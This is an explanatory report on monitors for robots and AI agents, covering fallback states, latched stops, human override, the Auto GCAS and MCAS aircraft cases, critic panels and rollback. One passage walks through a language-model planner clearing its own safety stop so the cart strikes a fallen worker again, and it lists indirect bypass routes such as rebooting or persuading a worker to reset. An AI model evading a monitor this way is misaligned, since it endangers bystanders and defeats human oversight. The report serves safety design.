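Staying still isn't always safe either. Suppose a care robot is holding a patient half a metre above a bed when the monitor detects that the robot is gripping too hard. If the robot cuts the power and its joints have no brakes, the patient falls onto the bed at about 3 m/s. If the joints lock, the grip keeps hurting the patient. The robot should instead loosen its grip to a preset force and lower the patient, which takes 5 seconds at 10 cm/s.

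If the monitor stops a robot that is lifting a patient because a nurse's arm is on the bed, the robot should hold the patient for a few seconds instead of lowering them. The stop signal therefore has to include the reason for the intervention, so that the robot can choose the right fallback. Holding the patient is only safe temporarily, because the patient can't stay in that position for an hour even if the robot can.

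Now suppose a wheeled kitchen robot is carrying a 30 cm wide pan filled with hot oil to 3 cm below the rim. Under steady braking at deceleration a, the surface tilts and the oil at the front edge rises by Ra/g, where R is the pan's radius and g is gravity. At the warehouse robot's 2 m/s², the rise is 0.15 × 2/9.81, or about 3 cm. When braking begins suddenly, the first wave can rise about twice as high, so the oil can spill over the rim.

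To keep that first wave inside the pan, the robot can brake at no more than about 1 m/s². It would then need 2 metres to stop from 2 m/s, instead of 1. If it can see only 1 metre ahead, it has to drive at 1.4 m/s or slower, even before allowing for any delay. So the monitor has to account for the fallback as soon as the robot picks up the pan, before any veto. Someone could also bump into a robot standing still with hot oil in its hands, so the lasting safe state is an empty-handed robot with the pan on a stable surface.

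The third robot is a cart that stops in the doorway of a fire exit because of a false alarm. It can stand there for hours without harming anyone, but if the building catches fire, it blocks the way out, and the spring-loaded brakes that made the stop reliable keep people from pushing it aside. The stopped cart is then no longer in a safe state, because its surroundings have changed.

The monitor can keep the cart from stopping in a doorway by letting it enter only when there is room for it on the far side. Drivers follow the same rule at level crossings. The cart also needs a brake release that anyone can work by hand, because a fault could still stop it in the doorway.

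The definition still works in these cases, but "without causing harm" has to cover harm from what the robot holds and from what it blocks. An engineer also has to state how long each safe state lasts and what would end it. Even when ISO 25785-1 is finished, it won't settle these questions for cases like the patient and the oil, because it excludes workplaces open to the public and loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids or molten metal.

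### Specifying a graded set of fallbacks

A robot that does varied work needs more than one fallback. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) recommends that factories define approved "exit states" for their robots, because stopping halfway through a physical action can create new risks. A humanoid carrying the pan of oil could have the following exit states.

| Fallback | When the monitor uses it | What must still work | How it ends |
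|---|---|---|---|
| Put the pan on a clear counter, then sit | Nobody can come close before it finishes | Cameras, arms, legs and balance | Seated with empty hands |
| Stand still and hold the pan level | Someone is too close for anything slower | Arms, balance and battery | Standing, for a few minutes at most |
| Sit down with the pan | Balance is getting worse or the battery is low | Arms, legs and balance, for about 2 seconds | Seated with hot oil |
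| Cut the power | Everything else has failed | Nothing | On the floor, with the oil |

The later fallbacks require less of the robot but have worse outcomes. Each row also needs to give the manoeuvre's measured time and the space it takes, so that the monitor can check whether it will finish before a person arrives. The Simplex architecture already makes this check for its single backup controller. With a graded set of fallbacks, the monitor has to repeat the check for each one and keep at least one available at all times.

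Engineers should write the table of fallbacks before the robot starts work, and the monitor should choose from it by applying a fixed rule to its own measurements. The planner shouldn't choose, because its mistake may be the reason for the veto. It can still contribute information, such as the location of a free counter, if the monitor checks that the counter is free. The rule also needs a default for when the measurements are unclear. Cruise's car had two reasonable fallbacks, staying put and pulling over, and chose the wrong one because it had misclassified the crash.

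What the robot should do also depends on the reason for the veto. Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard. If a delivery robot's mission expires while it is in a doorway, nothing dangerous has happened, and it should leave the doorway before it parks. Someone has to approve those last 2 metres of movement in advance, because the robot no longer has a current mission. Gill-Lakhowal proposes that factories record who approved the exit and how quickly the withdrawal reached the actuators.

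Fallbacks can fail as well. Suppose a humanoid sits down after every veto and loses its balance once in 1,000 attempts. With the 29 false stops per shift from the earlier warehouse example, it would fall about once every 34 shifts, and a fleet of 50 would average more than one fall per shift. False stops on a biped can therefore cause falls as well as delays. Whatever triggered the veto may also make the fallback more likely to fail. If the robot slips on a wet floor and triggers a stop, the same floor makes it harder to sit down.

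The monitor has to check that each fallback is working, not only that it has started. If a robot normally sits down in 2 seconds but its hips aren't at the right height after 3, the monitor should switch to a simpler fallback. It shouldn't return to a more complex one just because one sensor reading has improved, or the robot could keep switching between sitting and standing. The last fallback should work without any computer, as spring-loaded brakes do on a cart. A standing biped has no equivalent, so the only protection left is to keep people out of the area where it could fall.

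Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing a robot by withdrawing its authorisation at random moments and checking whether its response matches the approved plan. This can reveal moments when stopping is awkward that nobody had listed, but it takes many trials. If a task lasts 60 seconds and the robot spends 3 of them in a doorway, a random stop has a 1 in 20 chance of landing in the doorway, and testers need 59 trials for a 95% chance of hitting it. They should also time some stops for the moments they expect to be worst, such as when a pan has just left the stove or a patient has just left the bed.

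## Who has the last word among monitor, planner and person

After a fallback stops a robot, somebody has to decide when it may move again. If the planner has that authority, the monitor's veto may last only a few seconds. But if nobody on site has it, a cart that stopped by mistake in a fire exit will stay there.

### Four questions about authority

A monitor's authority depends on the answers to four questions:

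1. What may it command?
2. For how long?
3. Who can cancel an intervention while it is happening?
4. Who can switch the monitor off or change its rules?

A monitor may be allowed only to block commands and apply the brakes, or it may also be allowed to choose a movement itself, such as swerving around a pallet.

Suppose a reflection makes the warehouse robot's scanner report an obstacle that isn't there. A monitor that can only forbid actions stops the robot unnecessarily, while one that can steer might swerve it into the next lane, where a forklift is coming. But if a forklift is reversing towards the robot, only steering can prevent a collision. To steer safely, the monitor has to detect which parts of the floor are free. That takes more sensing and software, which makes the monitor harder to verify and more like the planner it is supposed to check.

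Engineers can compromise by letting the monitor steer within tight limits. For example, it might move the cart by at most 1 metre, at no more than 0.5 m/s, into space that its own scanner shows to be free. There has to be a limit on the total movement, not just on each command. If the monitor may turn the cart by 10 degrees at a time and a faulty sensor triggers it nine times, the cart ends up at a right angle to its course.

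### Latched and unlatched stops

An unlatched stop ends as soon as the monitor's readings are back within limits. A latched stop stays in force until a separate release condition is met. Hobbs and colleagues give examples of such conditions: the backup controller has run for a fixed time, the machine has reached a particular configuration, or a human operator has assessed the problem and hands back control.

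A latch is needed when the danger can outlast the reading that revealed it. A bumper switch, for example, reads normal again as soon as nothing presses on it, even if the robot has just knocked someone over. The release condition should therefore depend on what caused the stop. The warehouse robot could use these:

| Cause of the stop | What releases it |
|---|---|
| Someone walked through the stop zone | The zone has been empty for 2 seconds |
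| The scanner stopped sending data | A technician has found and repaired the fault |
| The bumper touched something | A person at the robot has looked around and under it |
| The plan broke a rule about closed aisles | An operator with authority over the mission has approved a new plan |

People walk through stop zones all day, so requiring a person to clear every stop would often leave robots waiting to be restarted, though the rule would be simpler. Some stops stay in force until they are released, but have no stated condition for release, like the halt in SafeGate's task safety contracts. The operator then has to improvise one.

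Releasing a stop should allow the robot to move again but not start it moving. IEC 60204-1 sets this rule for resetting emergency stops. The robot should also discard any commands left over from before the stop, because the scene may have changed. For example, a VLA stopped halfway through a one-second batch of actions should not carry out the other half.

### A planner that clears its own stop

Letting the planner clear stops could save most of the time a robot loses waiting for a person after each false stop, so developers have a reason to allow it. But it can go wrong, as in the following sequence. The cart is creeping along an aisle where a worker is kneeling beside a shelf.

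| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The bumper touches the worker, and the monitor stops the cart and latches the stop |
| 0.5 s | The worker falls over, and the bumper springs back |
| 0.6 s | The planner receives the message "stopped: bumper contact" |
| 3.0 s | The planner's camera image shows only the shelf, so it treats the stop as false, clears it and repeats the command to drive on |
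| 3.1 s | The monitor detects no contact, and the worker is lying below the scanner's beam, so the command goes through |
| About 4 s | The cart hits the worker again |

The monitor detected the contact and stopped the cart at once, but its veto delayed the second collision by only about three seconds. Most of that delay was the time the language model planner took to answer, so a faster planner would have shortened it.

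The planner may request that a stop be released and give its reasons, but the decision has to come from a person or from a fixed rule applied to the monitor's own measurements. Like the no-bypass rule, this restriction has to cover indirect routes. If the latch is stored only in temporary memory, a planner that can reboot the robot can clear the stop. A planner that can send messages might also tell a nearby worker that the bumper is stuck and ask for a reset, so the worker should see the monitor's record of the stop as well as the planner's explanation.

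Letting the planner order a stop is much less risky. An unnecessary stop usually only wastes time, though it can do harm if the robot stops in a bad place.

### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to fly into the ground. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, reports that the US Air Force had 34 F-16 crashes of this kind between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. The aircraft is typically undamaged until impact, but the pilot has passed out, become disoriented or focused on something else.

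The system is a Simplex switch that continuously simulates its backup, a recovery maneuver, and compares the predicted path with a stored map of terrain heights. When the path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground.

Earlier systems used a fixed altitude floor, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but that may be too low to save a fast aircraft in a steep dive. At 400 knots, an aircraft pulling 5 g follows an arc with a radius of roughly 1,100 metres. Ignoring the time it takes to roll upright, it loses about 16 metres of height pulling out of a 10-degree dive and about 540 metres pulling out of a 60-degree one. A floor high enough for the steeper dive would rule out low flying.

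In a 1995 study to work out how late the system could act, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The study measured the time available, which is how much longer a pilot could wait before a recovery would just scrape the ground. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the resulting design limit was 1.5 seconds. If the system takes over with less than 1.5 seconds available, its intervention doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

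The designers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Preventing collisions comes last because F-16 pilots dive at targets and fly low on purpose, sometimes in close formation, and an unexpected 5 g pull could itself cause an accident. Pilots can also switch the system off. During development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so.

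A rough calculation supports this ranking. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of these fatal crashes. If a more sensitive version could prevent all of them, but annoyed pilots so much that they switched it off for 10% of their flying, it would prevent only 90%, assuming crashes were equally likely throughout. The extra sensitivity would be worthwhile only if pilots left the system on more than 98% of the time.

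"Do no harm" also means that Auto GCAS must not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

The pilot can interrupt a recovery at any time, switch the system off, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. A disoriented pilot can also start a recovery manually. Unless the pilot intervenes, the system holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, then returns control automatically.

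In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. If the system had needed the pilot's consent, the aircraft would have crashed.

Lockheed Martin, which developed Auto GCAS with the Air Force and NASA, says the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force's figures differ. AFRL's undated page lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) gives the Air Force Safety Center's count as 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth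 fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that Lockheed Martin accepted only one of the three F-22 cases as a save. In one of the two disputed cases, the system sounded a warning and the pilot recovered the aircraft manually.

These counts are good evidence that the system saves lives. But they don't include needless pull-ups or flights with the system switched off, so they can't show how well the designers' ranking has worked.

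### MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a flight-control function, not a safety monitor. It was supposed to adjust the aircraft's handling when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too high. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

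On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), found that the flight-control system MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which was faulty, and that the pilots didn't know the system existed.

The pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on their control columns, which also move the stabiliser. But releasing the switches reset MCAS, and about five seconds later it pushed the nose down again because the sensor still read too high. This happened more than 20 times. The switches only delayed MCAS, much as the cart's monitor could only delay a planner that could clear the monitor's stop.

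The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, listed this reset as a separate safety issue, along with the single sensor and the amount of trim that MCAS could command. Each activation moved the stabiliser further, so several in a row could move it too far for the pilots to counteract with the control column.

Two cutout switches could disable MCAS, but they also disabled all other electric trim. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had the same problem, used these switches and landed safely. KNKT found that the crew left an incomplete defect report, and nobody corrected the fault before the next flight. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after takeoff on 10 March 2019, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). Its crew used the switches to turn off the electric trim but couldn't move the stabiliser by hand at high speed. After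 they turned the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

Boeing had followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes KNKT's conclusion that the assumptions about the crew's response were wrong, given that MCAS kept activating. MCAS was not the only cause, as KNKT listed nine contributing factors, some of which involved maintenance records.

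Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, and so that the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. If the sensors disagree by more than a set amount, the computer disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and tells the pilots, as the training company Sassofia (2020) describes. The four questions have different answers for each design:

| | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
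|---|---|---|---|
| What may it command? | A roll upright and a 5 g pull | Nose-down trim that could add up over repeated activations | Nose-down trim within a limit the pilots can overcome |
| For how long? | Until the aircraft is clear of the ground | Again and again while the sensor read high | One activation per high-angle event |
| Who can cancel it? | The pilot, at any time | The pilots, for about five seconds at a time | The pilots, using the control column |
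| Who can switch it off? | The pilot | The pilots, but only together with all electric trim | The pilots, and the computer if the sensors disagree |

A single Auto GCAS command is far more violent than a single MCAS command, but it ends once the danger has passed, and the pilot can stop it. A monitor that can steer a robot needs the same limits. When a person cancels a swerve, the monitor shouldn't repeat it five seconds later based on the same sensor reading. It could still brake, or warn the person that it continues to detect an obstacle.

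### Should a person be able to override the monitor?

The best argument for human override is that people can recognise errors that the monitor cannot. The crew on the earlier Lion Air flight saved the aircraft by switching off a system acting on false data. In a warehouse, an operator may know that the "obstacle" is a loose plastic sheet, or that the fire alarm has gone off and the cart must leave the doorway. Override also makes people more willing to use a monitor. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots trust Auto GCAS. According to Service to America Medals, pilots initially resisted the system because they didn't want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts.

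But people also switch off monitors that annoy them. Before the Tempe crash, the car's own emergency braking was off because it could conflict with Uber's system. People may also lack the time to judge whether a monitor is right, and they learn from false stops not to try. Suppose the warehouse robot makes 29 false stops per shift and one necessary stop every 20 shifts, or 580 false stops for each necessary one. An operator who overrides every stop without looking will be right 99.8% of the time, but will also override the necessary ones.

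How freely a person can override a monitor should also depend on who bears the risk. An F-16 pilot who overrides Auto GCAS mainly risks their own life, while a warehouse operator who overrides a cart's monitor risks the life of someone in the aisle. A robot's operator should therefore have less freedom to override than the pilot, even if both have equally good judgement.

A reasonable compromise is to let people cancel a single intervention while leaving the monitor on. An override could also slow the robot instead of removing its protection. At 0.3 m/s, the warehouse robot stops within about 2 cm once its brakes engage, so an operator holding down a button could safely guide it past the plastic sheet. Only someone responsible for the whole site should be able to switch the monitor off or change its rules, and not in the middle of a shift just to keep up with orders. If operators override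 the monitor often, the engineers should look for the cause of the false stops before they make overriding harder.

The case for an easy override is much stronger when a monitor can steer the robot than when it can only stop it. A stopped cart can usually wait a few minutes while somebody checks it, but a person has to cancel a wrong turn right away.

### When two monitors disagree

Monitors that can only forbid actions are fairly easy to combine, because the robot can usually obey all of them. If one limits the cart to 1 m/s and another to 0.5 m/s, the cart drives at 0.5 m/s or slower. A conflict arises if no command satisfies every rule. For example, one monitor may forbid the cart to stop in a fire exit while another forbids it to move because someone is standing just in front of it. Engineers have to decide in advance which rule takes priority. Here the cart should stay still and sound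 an alarm, since driving into the person would do immediate harm, while blocking the exit does harm only if there is a fire.

Monitors that steer can give contradictory commands more often. If an F-16 flying close to the ground is about to collide with another aircraft, a system that considers only the other aircraft might make the F-16 dive. The Air Force's combined system, Auto ICAS, chooses only among manoeuvres that avoid both the other aircraft and the ground. Hobbs and colleagues say that combining systems this way gives better solutions but greatly increases cost and development time. In 2021, AFRL wrote that a gap in the data link between aircraft was the one technical problem preventing Auto ICAS from entering service.

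Another design, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, keeps the monitors separate and deals with the most critical danger first. Engineers can then verify each monitor individually and add new ones more easily, but they also have to verify the component that chooses between them. The aircraft may break a less important rule to obey a more important one, for example by leaving its permitted airspace to avoid hitting the ground. The order of priority is therefore a safety decision, and it shouldn't depend on which monitor's message arrives first.

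Some monitors check other monitors. Hobbs and colleagues describe a failure monitor that prevents a recovery based on a dead or outdated sensor signal, and an interlock monitor that prevents one when the movement would be dangerous, such as when two robots are physically connected. When a monitor blocks a robot's faulty swerve, the robot should still have a simpler fallback. For example, a cart whose scanner has failed can still brake even though it can no longer choose a safe direction.

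### The monitor and the remote operator

A remote operator may have more information about the job than the monitor, but the operator's information about the scene is older. If the video arrives 0.5 seconds late and the operator takes 1 second to react, the warehouse robot travels 3 metres at full speed before it begins to brake. The monitor should therefore take priority when something is close to a moving robot, and the operator's driving commands should pass through the monitor, as the planner's do.

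The operator is better placed to make decisions that can wait, such as whether an aisle has reopened or where a delivery should go. The operator can also release some latched stops, but only if the cameras show what needs checking. After bumper contact, someone should look under the robot in person, because a camera above the wheels can miss what the robot missed. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian had failed to detect where she was.

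Remote release can easily become a formality. At one false stop per 10,000 decisions, a fleet of 50 warehouse robots would have 1,440 false stops per shift. One operator spending 20 seconds on each would need the full eight hours to clear them, with no time left for a difficult case. Hiring more operators would help, as would reducing false stops or automatically releasing robots when the cause is simple, such as someone crossing the aisle.

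An operator's override should end if the connection fails. Suppose an operator is guiding the cart past the plastic sheet at 0.3 m/s, and the cart needs a new signal every half second. If the signal stops, the cart travels at most 15 cm before it begins to brake, and the monitor's normal limits apply again.

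## How physical actions differ from document edits

Many office agents already have a kind of monitor. One model plans the job, another component carries out the steps, and a critic, usually a second language model, must approve each step before it takes effect. A design that can keep an agent from ruining a contract might also keep a robot from hitting someone.

The idea is reasonable. The parts match a robot's planner, executor and monitor, and a language model can judge things that no distance sensor can, such as whether medicine is going to the right ward. But the argument depends on four premises:

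1. The action can wait until the critic has reviewed it.
2. The critic can judge the action from the text of the proposal.
3. Someone can undo the action if the critic was wrong.
4. Doing nothing is harmless.

### Approval by several models

Some results from cloud computing are encouraging for this design. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) tested a panel of language models that reviews changes an AI agent wants to make to servers, databases and access rights. The reviewers come from different model families and have different roles, such as security or backups. They can read the relevant records but can't change anything. A separate program makes the change only after verifying their votes, so the design includes a no-bypass rule.

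When the proposing agent checked its own changes, it approved 18.5% of the unsafe ones and rejected 8.7% of the safe ones. The panel of varied reviewers approved 0.3% of the unsafe changes and rejected 3.1% of the safe ones. A panel made up of copies of one small model approved 21% of the unsafe ones, so adding reviewers without variety didn't help. He and Yu also simulated fully correlated errors among the varied reviewers, and unsafe approvals rose to 8.4%.

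The 500 test scenarios were synthetic, and the researchers labelled them themselves. None involved a robot or any other physical system.

### A contract and an aisle

Suppose an office agent has to change the payment term in a contract from 30 to 60 days and send the contract to a customer, and a warehouse robot has to cross an aisle that forklifts use. A critic reviews each step of both tasks.

| Step | What the critic sees | Time to decide | Cost of a refusal | What someone can reverse |
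|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract: plan the change | The request and the plan | Minutes | A short delay | Everything |
| Robot: plan the route | The request, the plan and a map | Minutes, while parked | A short delay | Everything |
| Contract: edit the draft | The exact old and new wording | Minutes | A short delay | Everything, from the saved version |
| Robot: drive up to the aisle | Sensor readings | 0.8 s from 3 m away | A stop beside the aisle | Its position, if the way back is clear |
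| Contract: send it | The final file and the address | Until the deadline | A delay, or a missed deadline | Nothing, though a correction can follow |
| Robot: cross the aisle | Whatever part of the aisle the sensors show | About a second | A wait, or a robot stuck in the forklifts' path | Its position, but not a collision |

The 0.8 seconds assumes the usual stopping distance of 1.4 metres at 2 m/s, including the delay before the brakes engage.

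The two tasks hardly differ at the planning step, so the office design works well for checking a robot's plan before it sets off. They differ more once the robot is moving, because there is less time to check each action. The contract agent also does something irreversible when it sends the email, but the critic can spend as long checking the email as it spent on the draft.

### How long an approval stays valid

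The cloud panel spends more time on riskier changes. He and Yu score each change's risk by the largest of three weighted numbers: its irreversibility, the sensitivity of the data, and its reach multiplied by the privileges it needs. Deleting one small backup can therefore score high even if it affects little else. Missing or outdated evidence raises the score further.

Low-risk changes go to two reviewers, who took a median of 1.45 seconds, and the riskiest go to seven, who took 4.12 seconds. The warehouse robot would travel 2.9 metres during the quicker review and 8.2 metres during the slower one. Higher speed makes a robot's mistakes more dangerous and leaves less time to review them.

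The robot could stop at the edge of the aisle and wait for approval, but the aisle might change while it waits. Suppose its sensors show 12 metres of clear aisle and forklifts drive at up to 3 m/s. A forklift just out of view could reach the crossing point in 4 seconds. The robot needs 3 seconds to travel the 4 metres that get it clear of the aisle, accelerating from a standstill at 1 m/s² up to 2 m/s. So the approval has to arrive within 1 second of the sensor reading. Even the two-reviewer panel would usually answer too late, and asking it again would produce another late answer.

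Cloud changes can also become unsafe while reviewers are considering them. He and Yu deal with this by tying every vote to a numbered version of the system's state. If another change takes effect first, the number changes and the approval lapses. A warehouse has no such counter, so only a new sensor reading can reveal that a forklift has turned into the aisle.

Like other slow monitors, the critic can decide whether the robot may use this crossing today, but a fast monitor has to check that the aisle is clear.

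### A harmless instruction and a blocked aisle

A critic that reads only the text of a proposal can miss what makes it dangerous. The main example in a 2026 literature review by Barak Or, who heads the company STATE16, is a warehouse robot told to "move to the target pallet". The planner proposes a shortcut through an aisle. The shortcut serves the task and its wording is harmless, but the map is out of date or a pallet is hidden from the robot's sensors.

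Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, works through the numbers. The robot drives at 1.2 m/s, reacts after 0.25 seconds and brakes at 1.6 m/s². With a margin of 0.2 metres, it needs

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 metres.

The sensors can reliably show only 0.8 metres to be clear, so the monitor should refuse the command "take the shortcut". It might approve the same words at 1 m/s, because that speed requires only 0.76 metres.

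A filter for harmful text would let the faster command through because the instruction isn't malicious. A motion controller might also accept it if it treats the old map as correct. Neither checks whether the robot has enough information about the aisle to enter it. Under Or's definition, approving the command is a "silent failure" even if the aisle turns out to be empty, because the robot had no good evidence that it was. This is a sensible way to count because a monitor that approves crossings based on old maps will be right on most days, and a record of successful crossings would hide the problem.

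The refusal depends on the 0.2-metre margin. Without it, the robot needs 0.75 metres and would stop 5 cm short of anything just beyond the visible area. The refusal therefore means that the robot had too little room for error in its brakes or its measurements, not that a crash was likely.

Timing matters because a robot's physical action may be impossible to undo. A late objection to a draft contract is still useful, since someone can restore the old wording. One proposed measure for robot monitors therefore counts only the dangerous proposals a monitor stops before the robot is committed to them. If a monitor objects to 95 out of 100 dangerous proposals but 30 of those objections arrive too late, it scores 65%.

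The review reports no original experiments, so it gives no evidence of how well a monitor can judge what it knows about a scene. That judgment may be the hardest part, since a better critic can't recover information that the sensors never captured.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, that safety needs three separately certified layers. They describe a care robot that has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00. A monitor can check in advance whether the plan respects rest periods. It needs the current state of the building to find out that Room 15 is closed for a medical procedure, and it can detect a resident stepping into the corridor only while the robot is moving. The example supports checking at three different times, but it is less clear whether that takes three separate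 components. Bensalem and colleagues also acknowledge that checks in sequence may be too slow for fast control loops.

Text isn't always enough to judge an action in digital work either. In an example from He and Yu, an agent short of disk space wants to empty a folder called "active". It takes the name to mean backups in progress, but the folder holds the database's only active restore points. The command is valid and the agent is authorised to run it, so a reviewer has to know which backups exist to see the problem. Cloud software can look up the list of backups and give every reviewer the same copy, but the warehouse robot has to estimate from its sensors what is in the aisle, part of which may be out of sight.

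### What rollback can restore

Rollback usually means returning an agent to an earlier checkpoint. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), it also includes compensating, where possible, for effects that have already happened.

Whether an action counts as reversible depends on the definition. In classical planning theory, as *POLAR* (2026) explains, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the initial state. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) uses a stricter test for software agents: the system must be able to restore the earlier state from its own snapshot, without outside help. Editing a draft passes both tests, but driving a robot into an empty aisle and back out passes only the planning test. Restoring a snapshot can't move the robot back, so it has to make the return trip, which takes time and clear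 floor.

A robot's software is much easier to restore than the robot's surroundings. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), any language-model agent can always discard part of its own context but can only partly reverse its effects on the world.

| What went wrong | What rollback can restore | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The planner recorded the wrong closed aisle | The earlier mission record | Nothing, if the robot hasn't moved |
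| The robot drove into the wrong aisle | Its position, if the way back is clear | Lost time, and delays for others |
| It delivered a tote to the wrong station | The tote's location | Any order already packed from it |
| It spilled soup | The plan and the arm's position | Soup on the floor |
| It hit someone | The plan and the software | The injury |

Restoring only the software can create a new hazard. If a kitchen robot holding a pan of hot oil is restored to a checkpoint from before it picked up the pan, its software may record its hands as empty. A warehouse robot that restores yesterday's map may plan a route through a pallet that arrived this morning, as in Or's example. The robot therefore has to measure its surroundings again after a rollback before it moves.

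### A test of rollback in simulation

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring framework for robots that includes rollback. Each skill comes with a record of what must be true before it starts, which permissions it needs, how risky it is and how to reverse it. The framework checks permissions and limits before a skill starts and monitors the skill while it runs. If something goes wrong, the framework chooses a response, such as retrying, rolling back or asking a person.

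The tests used a simulated robot arm on a mobile base, with 1,000 randomised trials per method and task. They compared the method with two systems written for the study. One was a version of a RoboGuard-style system, which checks plans only before the robot acts, and the other had safety checks inside each skill.

| Result | Checks before acting only | Checks inside each skill | Full framework |
|---|---|---|---|
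| Unauthorised actions stopped | 96.2% | 59.5% | 96.2% |
| Violations detected while acting | 0% | 35.1% | 61.3% |
| Unsafe continuation after a violation | 100% | 64.9% | 22.2% |
| Successful recovery | 38.3% | 58.0% | 90.7% |
| Successful rollback | 0% | 41.1% | 53.3% |

The RoboGuard-style system stopped as many unauthorised actions as the full framework, but it couldn't respond to anything that changed afterwards.

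The percentages are weak evidence about real robots, however. The simulation detected each violation with a probability Qin and colleagues set in advance. These settings averaged 60% across the test environments, so a detection rate of about 61% was expected. When they varied the setting from 0 to 1, the detection rate rose from 0 to 96.4%. They explain this relationship openly and present it as a trade-off with false alarms.

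The rollback figure also results from how the simulation worked. Some skills, such as inspecting an area, had nothing to reverse, and reversing the others succeeded in 88 to 92% of attempts. The test therefore shows that the framework's logic runs as designed, but not that a real robot arm could return a glass to its original place.

The framework detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close. It reacts to people only when someone has set it to the profile for shared spaces. This avoids needless stops in an empty test area, but a robot with the wrong profile could fail to stop for a person standing beside it.

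The word "rollback" can easily mislead when applied to physical actions. One skill record lists "release and retract" as the rollback for grasping an object. This returns the gripper to an open position away from the object, but if the arm has already lifted a glass a metre above the floor, letting go breaks it. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that software can't cancel a physical change, and that the robot has to restore safety by acting again. A robot holding the glass should lower it onto a table before letting go.

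### When waiting does harm

Refusing a document edit leaves the old draft unchanged, but refusing a movement leaves the robot wherever it is, which is harmless only if the robot is in a safe state.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they continue. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some replies came late, which added to the congestion.

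Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that Waymo's robotaxis froze during the power failure and caused traffic jams. Smith noticed that some were blocking other robotaxis, so clearing a jam might require releasing particular cars first. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the more serious possibility of hundreds of frozen cars blocking streets during an earthquake, flood or fire.

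Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the power cut, it decided to give the cars more information about outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

A review process that works on an ordinary day can fail when one event makes every robot need help at once. If the lights go out in a warehouse and 50 robots stop, an operator who needs 20 seconds per robot will take almost 17 minutes to respond to them all. Any robot that stopped in a fire exit should be handled first, so the operator needs a way to find it.

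Waiting can cause harm in an office too, for example if a contract isn't signed by its deadline. For times when the panel isn't available, He and Yu recommend an emergency route by which people can approve urgent changes.

### Properties that matter more than "physical"

Many digital actions are hard to reverse. An email can't be taken back once a customer has read it, and a deleted cloud archive may be permanently lost. *NaSh* (2025) notes that a cloud service may let a user undo an action only for a limited time, or without refunding the payment. Irreversible actions are rare among digital agents' actions, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with the company's own models. But when agents do make mistakes, they often can't undo them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods,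 calls rollback the rarest capability it found, and notes that the ability to undo outside effects such as payments is even rarer.

Software may also show an undo button that reverses less than users expect. *Task-State Governance* (2026) recommends marking the effects that an undo won't reverse, so that users aren't misled. A robot's control panel should also mark the effects of the robot's actions that an undo won't reverse.

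When an action can't be undone, developers can often hold it back until it has been checked. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent prepare irreversible actions but releases them only after checking the whole task. An email can still be right to send after an hour in such a queue, but a robot can't rely on hour-old approval to cross an aisle, because a forklift may have arrived since.

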